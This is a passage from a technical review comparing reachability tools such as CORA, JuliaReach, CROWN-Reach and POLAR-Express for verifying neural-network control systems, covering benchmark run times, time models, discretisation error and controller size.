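| POLAR-Express | Taylor models, layer by layer | Taylor models | polynomial; lost in the interval |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | polynomial zonotopes | possible through shared coefficients |
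| JuliaReach | zonotopes | Taylor models | at most linear; depends on the conversion |
| CROWN-Reach | linear bounds | Taylor models | linear; lost in the interval |
| immrax | linear bounds | boxes or polytopes | linear, inside the plant's equation |

A linear approximation of the controller is often enough when the set of states is small, because a controller with a smooth response is nearly linear there. Over a larger set, the error interval has to cover the curvature of a sigmoid or the corner of a ReLU, so the tool must either use a higher-degree polynomial or split the set.

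### Activation functions compared on the same plant

Huang and colleagues used six plants with four controllers each. For each plant, the activation functions vary while the initial set and goal set stay the same, so the results can help show whether sigmoid and tanh controllers are harder to verify than ReLU controllers. The table gives ReachNN's run time in seconds for each controller it verified.

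| Plant | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,184 | 779 | unknown | 589 |
| 2 | 128 | 280 | unknown | 543 |
| 3 | 982 | 1,467 | 1,481 | unknown |
| 4 | 396 | 253 | 244 | 108 |
| 5 | 5,487 | goal not reached | unknown | unknown |
| 6 (TORA) | 7,842 | goal not reached | goal not reached | 10,032 |

ReachNN verified all six ReLU controllers, but only four with sigmoid, four with mixed activations and two with tanh. The settings also differed, so these results can't be used to rank the activation functions. On plants 1 to 5, the polynomials had degree 1 for the ReLU controllers and degree 2 or 3 for the others. On plant 1, the ReLU run allowed a sampling error of 0.001 and the mixed run 0.01. With two state variables, the smaller error alone can multiply the number of samples by 100.

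TORA was the only benchmark on which the settings were the same for all four controllers. Its sigmoid controller had the smallest error bound of the four, 0.0083, but ReachNN did not prove that it reaches the goal, while Verisig did in 34 seconds. ReachNN's negative results for sigmoid and tanh on TORA do not refute the requirement, because they refer to the seventh control period and Verisig's proofs refer to the tenth.

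Some failures were also caused by the controller. On plant 5, POLAR-Express later showed that the sigmoid controller does not meet the requirement, even with a larger goal set. The controllers are separately trained networks that steer the plant along different paths, so they differ in more than activation function.

Wang and colleagues ran several tools on the same six plants, with changed goal sets for two of them. Their TORA times, in seconds, are for the small initial set, with the same goal and ten control periods for every controller. All controllers have three hidden layers of 20 neurons. The POLAR-Express times are for a single thread.

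| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | Tanh | ReLU with tanh output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Verisig 2.0 | – | 24.3 | 18.8 | – |
| CORA | 8.6 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| JuliaReach | 19.6 | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.6 |

Which activation function is fastest to verify depends on the tool. POLAR-Express was fastest on ReLU, and across all six plants its analysis of the network took between 2 and 135 times as long for sigmoid or tanh. One likely reason is that it treats ReLU specially. In a small set of states, many neurons stay on one side of zero, and the tool then doesn't need to approximate them. With CORA, the ReLU run on every plant took at least as long as any sigmoid or tanh run that it completed.

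JuliaReach took almost the same time in every test. Wang and colleagues traced most of this time to memory allocation. They timed the first run of each analysis, which in Julia also includes compiling the code. JuliaReach's results varied with the plant but not with the activation function. It reached a definite result for all four controllers on plants 1, 3, 4 and 6, and returned unknown for all four on plants 2 and 5.

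The developers of one of the tools ran these comparisons and chose the settings for the others. They aimed for sets of similar size and compared run times, but an expert in CORA or JuliaReach might have found better settings.

### The TORA times of 2026

The 2026 competition seems to give a much clearer answer. On TORA, JuliaReach needed 66 seconds for the ReLU controller and a fraction of a second for the other two. All times are in seconds:

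| Tool | ReLU | Sigmoid | ReLU/tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 9.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| CROWN-Reach | 2.9 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| immrax | – | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| JuliaReach | 65.6 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

But the ReLU column is for a different problem. The TORA descriptions in the second section show that the ReLU controller has a different requirement, a longer control period and twice as many periods to cover. Its initial set also has more than 400 times the volume.

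JuliaReach split the large initial set into 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 boxes, each about as large as the sigmoid controller's whole initial set, and analysed them one after another. This took 65.6 seconds over 20 control periods, or 0.014 seconds per box and period. The sigmoid controller, with one box and ten periods, took 0.015 seconds per period, and the ReLU/tanh controller took 0.012. The 450-fold difference in time between ReLU and sigmoid therefore comes almost entirely from the number of boxes and periods.

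CROWN-Reach reversed the order and was fastest on the ReLU controller, although it also had to split the initial set, into 12 pieces that it can process in parallel.

The sigmoid and ReLU/tanh controllers share an initial set, a control period and a requirement. Depending on the tool, verification took 7 to 50 percent less time for the ReLU/tanh controller than for the sigmoid one. Changes to the software had a larger effect. According to Sasaki and colleagues, JuliaReach took 232 seconds on the ReLU problem in 2025, and this later fell to 66 seconds, mainly because its Taylor-model libraries were rewritten.

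## Discrete time, continuous time and sampled control

An engineer can describe the same control loop with three models of time, and a property proved for one model may not hold for another. In a discrete-time model, the plant jumps from x(k) to x(k+1) with no states in between. In a sampled model, the plant follows a differential equation, and the controller computes an input at each sampling instant and holds it until the next. In a continuous-feedback model, the plant also follows a differential equation, but the network computes the input from the current state at every instant.

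| Time model | Tools that accept it natively |
|---|---|
| Discrete-time plant | OVERTVerify, OvertPoly, FABRIC, CLIPPER, NNV, Verisig |
| Continuous plant, sampled controller | Sherlock, Verisig, ReachNN, POLAR-Express, NNV, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach |
| Continuous plant, continuous feedback | immrax |

The plant x′ = u shows how much the choice can matter. With a control period of 0.5 seconds, the sampled loop obeys x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u, the same rule as the small loop in the first section. If the controller is u = −x, a state that starts at 1 falls to 0.5 after one period in the sampled loop and to 0.61 under continuous feedback. Both loops settle at zero, so the difference is harmless for most purposes.

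With the stronger controller u = −5x, continuous feedback brings the state down to 0.08 in half a second, but the sampled loop diverges, as the first section showed. A tool that assumes continuous feedback would correctly prove that its model converges, but the proof would not apply to a controller that reads the state twice a second. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) warns that strong feedback laws in general can fail under sample-and-hold if the gain or the sampling time is too large. *Data-Driven Modeling of Global Bifurcations and Chaos in a Mechanical System* (2026) explains that sampling adds a delay to the loop, since the controller acts on a reading that can be almost one sampling period old.

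Real controllers also need time to compute. Verisig models the computation as instantaneous, whereas *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) only requires it to take less than one control period.

### What forward Euler does to a plant

To turn a differential equation x′ = f(x) into a discrete-time plant, Sasaki and colleagues use *forward Euler integration*:

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k))Δt.

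The formula assumes that the state keeps its current rate of change for the whole step Δt. CLIPPER, by Akinwande and colleagues, defines a plant in the same form, with the control input and a disturbance added to f.

For a weight on a spring, with x₁′ = x₂ and x₂′ = −x₁, the true state moves around a circle and its distance from the origin never changes. With Δt = 0.1, Euler's formula gives the next state (x₁ + 0.1x₂, x₂ − 0.1x₁), and the square of its distance from the origin is

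(x₁ + 0.1x₂)² + (x₂ − 0.1x₁)² = 1.01(x₁² + x₂²).

The radius therefore grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step. After 200 steps, or 20 seconds, it is 2.7 times as large as it should be.

These are also the equations of TORA's cart without the pull of the rotating arm. In the benchmark with the ReLU controller, the cart starts at a radius of 0.85 to 0.99 and has to stay within [−2, 2] for 20 seconds. Without the arm, the real cart would easily stay within these bounds, but the Euler version would leave them from every starting state. A tool that analysed the Euler version exactly would report a violation that the physical system doesn't have.

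Euler's method can also hide a violation. The state of the unstable plant x′ = x grows from 1 to 2.72 in one second, but ten Euler steps of 0.1 take it only to 2.59. A discrete-time proof that the state stays below 2.65 during that second would be correct for the model, even though the plant exceeds the bound.

Shorter steps reduce the error. With Δt = 0.01, the spring's radius grows by only 10 percent in 20 seconds, but the tool has to compute 2,000 steps. A model can take several Euler steps within one control period while it holds the input constant. TORA's ReLU controller requires this because its control period is one second, and a single Euler step of that length would multiply the cart's radius by √2. Linear plants don't need Euler steps, because a matrix exponential gives the exact state at the next reading. For the spring, this is a rotation by 0.1 radians from one reading to the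 next.

### States between the samples

Even an exact discrete-time model covers only the states at its steps. Suppose a weight on another spring moves as x(t) = sin(πt), with t in seconds, and has to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The weight is at 0 at every whole second, so a model with one-second steps satisfies the requirement, even though the weight reaches 1 or −1 halfway between steps.

This gap matters when the requirement is to avoid something. If the requirement is to reach a goal at some time, one sampled state inside the goal is enough, provided the model computes that state correctly.

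Tools for continuous plants cover the time between steps by enclosing the plant's possible states at every moment. With a discrete-time tool, the engineer can add a safety margin instead. If a distance changes by at most 10 metres per second and the steps are 0.1 seconds long, then between two steps it can fall at most 0.5 metres below the smaller of its values at those steps. Proving a minimum distance of 5.5 metres at the steps therefore proves a minimum of 5 metres throughout. The margin doesn't cover errors in the values at the steps, so a model built with Euler's formula needs an additional allowance.

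For certificates, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, derive a margin that is meant to cover both the Euler error and the error of a neural network that stands in for the plant. They check that a Lyapunov function V decreases over one Euler step of length T, and require it to decrease faster than necessary by

e = ½T(L_V·L_f + L_W)M + L_V·ε.

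M is the largest speed of the state, and L_V, L_f and L_W are Lipschitz constants of V, the closed-loop equations and V's rate of change, respectively. The last term contains ε, the largest error of the network that replaces the plant. If the inequality holds with this margin, V also decreases in continuous time.

For x′ = −x on [−1, 1] with V = x² and an exact plant model, the margin is e = 3T. The condition holds only where |x| is above about 0.4 at T = 0.1, and above about 0.12 at T = 0.01. It can never hold at x = 0, because V is already zero there and cannot decrease. An engineer using the theorem therefore has to exclude a region around the resting state, although the theorem as stated does not exclude one.

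The margin has two more limits. Zhou and colleagues define ε as the largest error on a grid of points, so ε may miss larger errors between those points. Their conclusion also applies to a controller that acts continuously, so a sampled controller needs a further allowance because it acts on old readings between samples.

### Why immrax disagrees about the single pendulum

In the 2026 competition, the time model has its clearest effect on the single pendulum. The pendulum's angle θ from upright follows θ″ = 2 sin θ + 8u, where the controller sets the torque u every 0.05 seconds. The pendulum starts at an angle between 1 and 1.175, moving away from upright at a speed of up to 0.2, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 from 0.5 seconds onward.

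CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify the sampled loop. immrax assumes continuous feedback and finds a violation, in which a simulation from the largest starting angle and speed has not entered the permitted range after 0.5 seconds. Both results can be correct because they are about different systems. The benchmark specifies a 0.05-second control period, so only the three proofs apply to it.

The sampled controller meets the deadline and the continuous one misses it, even though the sampled controller acts on older information. Sampling also speeds up the plant x′ = u with u = −x. Starting from x = 1, the state after ten periods of 0.05 seconds is 0.599 with sampled control and 0.607 with continuous control, because each held command was computed from the slightly larger state at the last reading. If the pendulum's torque lags in the same way, it pushes a little harder on the way back.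 The effect is small, so it could change the verdict only if the pendulum crosses the limit close to the deadline. The splitting that some tools needed also suggests a narrow margin. JuliaReach used 12 boxes, and in the 2025 competition NNV verified the sampled loop only after dividing the initial set into 1,400 regions, as Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report.

Attitude control, in which a rigid body must avoid a set of orientations and rotation speeds for three seconds, looks like a second case, but the evidence is contradictory. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verify the sampled version. Sasaki and colleagues' results table lists the benchmark as falsified by immrax, but their text says that immrax verified it. A later passage agrees with the table, listing attitude control among the benchmarks where continuous feedback can change the outcome. The 2025 report contains the same contradiction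 and adds that immrax found counterexamples. The benchmark's description may have caused the confusion, since it requires the system to avoid the unsafe set and then says that the aim is to show that this requirement does not hold. Readers who need immrax's result can rerun the published code.

### Faster controllers are harder to verify

A shorter control period brings the sampled loop closer to continuous feedback and usually improves control. It also makes verification harder, as ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak found in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering angle. A second network generates the images from the position and heading so that the problem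 is tractable.

The method divides the two state variables into 128 × 128 cells and builds a graph of possible moves between cells, as Sun and colleagues did for their robot. It then searches backwards for cells from which the aircraft might leave the runway.

| Controller | 1 Hz | 2 Hz | 10 Hz | 100 Hz | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells shown to be safe | 90% | 89% | 76% | 0% | 84% |

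Every column uses the same control law, so the drop to zero comes from the method. In a hundredth of a second, the aircraft moves at most 5 centimetres, while a cell is about 16 centimetres wide if the 128 cells span 20 metres. An aircraft at the edge of a cell can cross into the next one in a single step, but the graph doesn't record that it has only just entered. The graph therefore contains paths on which the aircraft advances by a cell at every step while its heading stays in the same cell. These paths lead off the runway, although no real aircraft could follow them.

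For continuous feedback, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues fit a linear formula to the network's output around each cell and add an uncertainty range to cover the difference between the two. CORA then follows the plant and this formula together for a longer time step, so the number of moves between cells no longer depends on how often the controller acts. The weak point is the uncertainty range, which is estimated from sampled states. Two neural-network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, could neither confirm nor refute it for about 80 percent of the cells, even though α,β-CROWN had up to 12 hours per query. In a few of the remaining cells, they found outputs that exceeded the range by around 5 percent. Widening the range by 10 percent reduced the safe share only to 83 percent, but most of the checks still failed to finish. The figures for fixed frequencies rely on the same kind of range, so none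 of the percentages in the table is fully proven.

*Verse* (2026), a paper on verifying systems of several interacting agents, measures the effect of sampling separately from the effect of enclosing the reachable set again at every sample. The plant has two state variables, and its controller, which is not a neural network, runs at 100 Hz for one second. When the tool handled the sampling inside one continuous calculation, the set grew by a factor of 1.21. When it treated each sample as a separate transition and approximated the set again each time, the set grew by a factor of 105 and the run took 16 times as long.

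A higher sampling frequency can reduce some errors and increase others. An error in the control input acts on the plant for only one period, so halving the period roughly halves its effect. But if a tool encloses the set in a new box at each reading, it can add an error each time, however short the period is. Suppose a loop halves every deviation each second and each new box adds an error of 0.001. With one reading per second, the total error settles at 0.002. With 50 readings per second, it settles at about 0.073, because the loop has little time to shrink one error before the tool adds the next.

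### CartPole: 500 readings in ten seconds

CartPole runs for 500 control periods of 0.02 seconds. The cart's position and the pole's angle start within 0.1 of zero, and their speeds within 0.05. From the eighth second on, the position, angle and angular speed must all stay within 0.001 of zero, so small errors that would not matter for TORA can decide the result.

CORA verifies CartPole only after shrinking the initial set to 40 percent of its radius in each direction, which leaves 2.6 percent of the volume. That run took 227 seconds. Covering the original set would require 81 pieces of this size. Verifying them one after another would take about five hours if the outer pieces were no harder to verify than the central one. CROWN-Reach returned unknown on a benchmark listed in its results as "Balancing", which is presumably CartPole. JuliaReach and immrax have no listed result for CartPole.

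Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the computed sets too loose for most tools. The requirement's narrow tolerance probably also contributes, but the competition did not test the two factors separately. The benchmark description calls the 0.02 seconds a "latency", which could mean a delay between reading and acting, but the competition report's later remarks on the frequency of the control steps support interpreting it as the control period.

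### VerticalCAS: a system defined in discrete time

VerticalCAS needs no conversion, because its description already consists of one-second steps. The state contains the intruder's relative altitude h, the aircraft's climb rate v, the time τ until the two aircraft meet horizontally, and the last advisory. Each of the nine possible advisories has its own ReLU network with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. At every step, the network for the last advisory gives nine scores, and the highest score determines the new advisory. The pilot then chooses an acceleration a, and the altitude and climb rate become

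h(k+1) = h(k) − v(k) − 0.5a,  v(k+1) = v(k) + a.

These formulas are exact if the acceleration stays constant throughout each one-second step. Forward Euler would omit the 0.5a term, which is up to 5.4 feet per step.

A tool for this benchmark must track which network comes next. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores over the current set and checks that one advisory has the highest score throughout the set. If two advisories were possible, the tool would have to follow both, each with a different network at the next step. CORA's custom algorithm covers both pilot strategies described earlier, while JuliaReach's always chooses the middle acceleration.

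The competition report contains two errors that matter when writing such code from it. The printed formula increases τ by one at each step, although the text says that τ decreases. The report also gives the climb rates required by the advisories as 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is presumably feet per minute, which makes the limit 25 feet per second. The unit affects the dynamics because the pilot stops accelerating once the climb rate complies with a repeated advisory.

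The aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below the intruder, but only at the ten steps. If an engineer widens the zone to 101.4 feet on each side, a proof at those steps covers every moment of the ten seconds. This is because acceleration is at most a third of gravity, or 10.7 feet per second squared, so the altitude between two steps differs from a straight line by at most 10.7/8 ≈ 1.34 feet. At climb rates of a few tens of feet per second, the aircraft also cannot cross the 200-foot zone within one step.

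## Controller size and what else drives the cost

Each of the nine VerticalCAS networks has 100 hidden neurons, for a total of 900, but only one network acts at a time. Most controllers in verified loops are about as small as one of these networks. Those in the star-set studies of 2019 and 2020 had 50 to 200 neurons. Those in the 2026 competition have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and the largest single controller whose size is stated, for spacecraft docking, has 512 neurons.

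Networks verified on their own can be far larger. Tran and Xiang reported in 2020 that star-set methods had already been applied to VGG16 and VGG19, two image classifiers with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, compared with about 68,000 in the docking controller. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues still describe the competition's controllers as fairly simple compared with some networks that tools can analyse in isolation. But a typical test of an image classifier checks whether small changes to one picture can change its label, and the tool passes one set through the network once. In CartPole, it has to do so 500 times, and the errors from each pass carry over to the next.

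The number of neurons is also a crude measure of size. Unicycle's controller has 500 neurons in a single hidden layer and about 3,500 weights and biases. The attitude controller has only 192 neurons, but they form three layers of 64, so it has about 9,000 weights and biases. Doubling the width of every hidden layer roughly quadruples the number of weights between them, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it.

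### What makes each method slow

Size affects the methods in different ways, and for several of them it is not the main cost:

| Method | Cost grows fastest with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | unstable neurons | each one can double the number of pieces |
| MILP (OVERTVerify, OvertPoly) | unstable neurons and periods per program | each unstable neuron needs a binary variable in every period |
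| Finite-state models | state variables | the number of cells multiplies with each variable |
| One polynomial for the whole controller (Sherlock, ReachNN) | controller inputs | the tool has to sample the whole input space |
| Taylor models, layer by layer (Verisig 2.0, POLAR-Express) | state variables, then width | every neuron carries a polynomial in all the state variables |
| Zonotopes (CORA, JuliaReach) | approximated neurons and periods | each approximation adds a coefficient, until the tool merges some |
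| Linear bounds (CROWN-Reach, CLIPPER) | pieces after splitting | one pass is cheap, but loose bounds require many |

The number of unstable neurons depends on both the network and the set of states. Tran and Xiang therefore list the input set, along with network size, as a main influence on the run time of exact methods. They also warn that some approximate methods reputed to scale well can handle only small input sets, because their errors grow very quickly on larger ones.

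State variables also increase computation time when a tool has to split the initial set, because halving the set along every dimension gives 4,096 pieces for twelve variables.

Loose sets also take longer to process. The simple combination of α,β-CROWN and Flow* described earlier took 1,806 seconds on a cruise-control loop with a 60-neuron controller and returned "unknown", while POLAR-Express verified the same loop in under five seconds. Wang and colleagues explain that a large over-approximation slows the computation for every later control period.

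### POLAR-Express on one thread and on twelve

The 2023 comparison by Wang and colleagues covers controllers of several sizes and reports network and plant times separately, but it includes no experiment in which the controller grows while the plant stays the same. They ran POLAR-Express with one thread and with twelve on a six-core processor. Only the network analysis uses the extra threads. The times below are in seconds, and the plant times are from the single-threaded runs.

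| Problem | Controller inputs | Hidden layers | Periods | Network, 1 thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 4, sigmoid | 3 | 2 × 20 | 10 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Plant 5, sigmoid | 3 | 3 × 100 | 10 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 0.02 |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Cruise control, tanh | 6 | 3 × 20 | 50 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 0.14 |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | 6 | 3 × 64 | – | 10.1 | 8.0 | 0.5 |
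| Docking, tanh | 6 | 2 × 64 | 120 | 25.5 | 15.8 | 29.8 |
| Quadrotor, sigmoid | 12 | 3 × 64 | – | 809.4 | 316.8 | 197.6 |

Plants 4 and 5 come closest to isolating the effect of network size, because both have three state variables and run for ten periods. The larger controller has about 43 times as many weights, and its analysis took 22 times as long. With the ReLU controllers for the same two plants, the analysis took 60 times as long. So the time grew very roughly in proportion to the number of weights, although the plants also differ in other ways.

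The gap in verification time between TORA and cruise control is mostly due to the number of periods. Both controllers have three layers of 20 neurons, and POLAR-Express took about 0.07 seconds per period on one and 0.09 on the other.

Attitude control and the quadrotor show a much larger effect. Their hidden layers are identical, but the quadrotor has twice as many inputs and took 80 times as long. A longer horizon probably explains part of this, since the competition's version of attitude control lasts 30 periods and its version of the quadrotor lasts 50. The polynomials account for much of the rest. A full polynomial of degree 3 has 84 coefficients in six variables and 455 in twelve, so multiplying two of them term by term takes about 29 times as many steps in twelve variables.

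Wang and colleagues name the number of state variables, the length of the control period and the number of periods as the key factors in scalability, but not network size. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, ran for almost five hours on the quadrotor and failed within the first period.

A tool's settings can affect its running time as much as any of these factors. The sigmoid controllers for plants 1 and 3 both have two inputs and two layers of 20 neurons, but POLAR-Express needed four times as long per period for plant 3. Wang and colleagues tuned each tool separately for each problem, so two rows of the table may differ in polynomial degree as well as in the system.

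Using twelve threads shortened the network analysis for every problem in the table with four or more controller inputs, but lengthened it for plants 4 and 5, even though plant 5's controller has 300 neurons. Starting and coordinating threads takes time, and Wang and colleagues consider the extra threads better suited to systems with many state variables. On the quadrotor, twelve threads cut the network time by a factor of 2.6, but the total time fell only from 1,007 to 529 seconds, about 200 of which went to analyzing the plant.

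### What graphics processors have changed

According to Akinwande and colleagues, verifiers for isolated networks can handle large networks because they combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors (GPUs) with splitting. Two tools have since applied this technique, to different extents, to networks in a control loop.

In CROWN-Reach, only the network analysis can run on a GPU. With a GPU, a larger controller should add relatively little run time, but the analysis of the plant is no faster. The 2026 competition did not measure how much a GPU helps. The competition server's specification lists a 64-core processor and no GPU, so CROWN-Reach's times there probably come from the processor alone.

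CLIPPER uses linear bounds for the plant as well. On TORA with a 300-neuron ReLU controller, it took 0.7 seconds, compared with 562 for OvertPoly. Part of the speedup may come from different hardware, because the times for OvertPoly and OVERTVerify are identical to those in the earlier OvertPoly paper and may have been copied from it.

So far, these gains have let tools solve existing problems faster and solve more of them. CLIPPER's tests use the competition's controllers, none of which is large, and in September 2026 Akinwande and colleagues still called scalability the central obstacle.

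They also suggest that CORA failed on two of their larger problems, the airplane and attitude control, because the computation its sets require grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. That is doubtful for attitude control, because CORA verified the continuous-time version, with the same six state variables and 192 neurons, in 5.2 seconds in the 2026 competition. The discrete-time model or CORA's settings in their test seems a more likely cause.

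### Two controllers of the same size

If size predicted difficulty, CORA's times in the 2026 competition should rise with the number of neurons:

| Problem | Hidden neurons | Periods | CORA's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 100 | 50 | verified in 3.2 s |
| Navigation, robust training | 128 | 30 | verified in 2.3 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 128 | 30 | verified in 412 s |
| Attitude control | 192 | 30 | verified in 5.2 s |
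| Unicycle | 500 | 50 | verified in 8.0 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 512 | 40 | unknown after 95 s |

Without the standard navigation controller, there would be a loose trend. With it, the slowest proof belongs to one of the smaller networks.

The organisers included the navigation pair to study how training affects verification. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must avoid a square obstacle between 1 and 2 in both coordinates, then be within 0.5 of the origin in both coordinates after six seconds. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 ReLU neurons and a tanh output. The developers trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from individual states. They trained the other by representing the uncertainty about each state as a set and updating the weights according to the controller's response to the whole set.

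| Tool | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s, with repeated splitting | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax (continuous feedback) | no result | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA was 181 times as fast on the robustly trained controller as on the standard one. CROWN-Reach was only six times as fast, but that understates the difference in work, because the standard controller needed 26 times as many pieces. CROWN-Reach analyses the pieces in parallel, and the robustly trained controller's 25 pieces may not have kept all 64 cores busy.

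One likely reason is that the controllers differ in how strongly they react to small differences in the state. An enclosure that grows by 10 percent per period is 17 times as wide after 30 periods, while one that shrinks by 5 percent ends at about a fifth of its original width. Training on sets penalises reactions that spread nearby states apart. The controllers may also steer the robot along different routes, and a route further from the obstacle leaves more room for loose enclosures. The competition did not separate the two effects.

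CLIPPER's results show the same pattern. It took 865 seconds on one navigation controller and 106 on the other, both longer than the 79 seconds it took on Unicycle, whose controller has 500 neurons. CORA was also faster on the second navigation controller in that test, taking 7 seconds instead of 265, which suggests that the second controller is the robustly trained one.

The competition has one other pair of controllers whose names refer to robustness, for the double pendulum. Those two have different requirements and control periods, so they cannot serve as a second test, and one pair is weak evidence for a general rule about training. But an engineer who can still retrain the controller has reason to try that before looking for a faster tool, especially since the racing-car study described earlier also found some larger networks easier to verify than smaller ones.

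### Spacecraft docking: a linear plant that no tool verifies

The docking benchmark looks easy on paper. One spacecraft approaches another in a plane, and four linear equations describe its position (x, y) and velocity relative to the target. The controller has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons and acts once per second for 40 seconds. The spacecraft's speed must never exceed

0.2 + 0.002054·√(x² + y²),

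so it has to slow down as it gets closer.

CORA and JuliaReach return "unknown", and no result is listed for the other two tools. In CLIPPER's tests, none of the tools that accept the problem solved the discrete-time version either. The initial set seems to matter more than the nonlinear requirement, which Sasaki and colleagues blame. Each position coordinate starts anywhere between 70 and 106 metres, and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second. The starting speed can therefore reach 0.28·√2 ≈ 0.396 metres per second, while the speed limit at the nearest starting position, (70, 70), is 0.403. Some starting states are within 0.008 metres per second of violating the limit.

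At that position, a spacecraft moving towards the target at the fastest starting speed would break the limit after about 11 seconds without thrust, so the proof has to show that the controller brakes in time. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the force lies between −1 and 1 newton along each axis, and the spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms. A tool that used only this force range would have to allow for an acceleration of 0.083 metres per second squared along each axis, and within a tenth of a second it could no longer rule out a violation. The tool therefore has to take into account how the force depends on the state, over a range of positions 36 metres wide in each direction.

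JuliaReach's partial result supports this explanation. JuliaReach verified the requirement in seven seconds when the velocity ranges were halved to between −0.14 and 0.14. The controller, the nonlinear speed limit and the wide range of positions were unchanged. But the fastest starting speed was now 0.198, which is below the limit at any distance from the target, and the smallest initial margin grew from less than 0.008 to 0.205. The proof covers a quarter of the original initial set by volume, and the other three quarters contain all the starting states close to the limit.

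Wang and colleagues used an easier version of the problem in 2023. The spacecraft started 24 to 26 metres away along each axis, with a single fixed velocity, and the margin was at least 0.075. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR-Express all verified it, although it lasted 120 periods instead of 40. The controller was also smaller, with two layers of 64 neurons, so this comparison alone cannot separate the effects of controller size and initial set. The results show that a speed limit with square roots does not by itself prevent verification.

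They made that speed limit a fifth state variable with its own differential equation. Anyone who reuses the model should check this equation, because the printed version divides by the speed limit, while differentiating the formula gives division by the distance √(x² + y²). At the start of their problem, the two divisors differ by a factor of more than 100.

### Controllers that read camera images

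The competition's controllers have at most 12 inputs, whereas an image of only 16 by 8 pixels has 128. Besides handling the larger input, a verifier needs a model of which images the camera could produce in each state to follow the loop from one period to the next, and no equation describes that. In 2020, Tran and Xiang wrote that verification could not yet handle control loops that contain perception components. They considered formal models of the environment unrealistic and named image-generating networks and realistic simulators as the best available substitutes.

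The image-generating network for the taxiing aircraft in the previous section was such a substitute, or *surrogate*. Joining it to the perception network gives one larger network whose inputs are the state variables and any random inputs of the generator. The pixels become values between two layers, so the tool doesn't have to split or sample the space of all images. The verification problem then has fewer inputs but more neurons, and linear bound propagation handles many neurons much better than many inputs.

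Cai, Fan and Bak build on the surrogate approach in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems Using Composition and Unrolling* (2025). *Composition* means analysing the generator, the controller and the plant's next step as one function, which keeps the link between each state and its control input. *Unrolling* chains several copies of this function, one per control period, so the tool does not have to enclose the states in a new set after every period. However, unrolling also makes the network deeper. If the generator and controller have ten layers together, five periods make a network of at least 50 layers.

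The proof holds only for images the generator can produce. If the real camera captures glare, rain or a worn runway marking that the generator never produces, the controller may respond in a way the proof does not cover. The racing car's LiDAR model, which left out reflected beams, had the same weakness. Comparing generated images with recorded ones can make a surrogate more credible, but a finite set of recordings cannot prove that the surrogate covers everything the camera will capture.

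## How the tools compare on shared benchmarks

Many of the run times in the previous sections come from ARCH-COMP, which has held a yearly round for neural-network control systems since 2019. It is the only regular event where several of these tools attempt the same problems on the same computer. In September 2026, CLIPPER's developers published a second comparison that uses many of the same problems but has very different results for some tools.

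### Rules and entrants

Each tool's developers choose its settings and submit it as a Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run. Since 2023, all tools have run on a common server, which in 2026 had a 64-core processor and 995 gigabytes of memory. In 2019, developers timed their tools on their own machines, and the one used for Sherlock had 8 gigabytes of memory.

Participants choose the benchmarks in an online forum that anyone can join. Sasaki and colleagues do not rank the tools, and they warn that the choice of benchmarks involved compromises and may favour some tools.

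NNV, Sherlock and Verisig entered the first round, which had five benchmarks. By 2025 there were twelve benchmarks and five tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach, NNV and the new entrant immrax. All of these except NNV returned in 2026, and the 2026 report gives no reason for its absence. In 2025, according to Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, NNV verified nine problems and falsified six. CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same answer on all 15, so the 2026 field still included tools that had solved every problem NNV solved in 2025.

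A benchmark can change but keep its name. In the 2019 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, TORA's state had to stay within 1 of zero instead of 2, and CartPole had different equations and a controller that could only push left or right at full force. Unicycle has kept the same initial set, goal and controller size. Sherlock took 329 seconds on it in 2019, and three tools took 7 to 11 seconds in 2026, but on a much more powerful computer.

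### The results of 2026

The twelve benchmarks contain 23 problems because some have several controllers or starting conditions. In the table, V means verified, F means falsified and ? means unknown, and the number after each symbol is the run time in seconds. An asterisk marks a proof for a smaller initial set, and a dash means the tool has no listed result. Where the competition report omits an activation function or a network size, the table uses the description by Akinwande and colleagues.

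| Problem | Plant, state variables | Controller (hidden layers) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax (continuous feedback) | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | nonlinear, 6 | ReLU, 5 × 20 | V 3.2 | V 2.9 | V 0.12 | V 0.5 |
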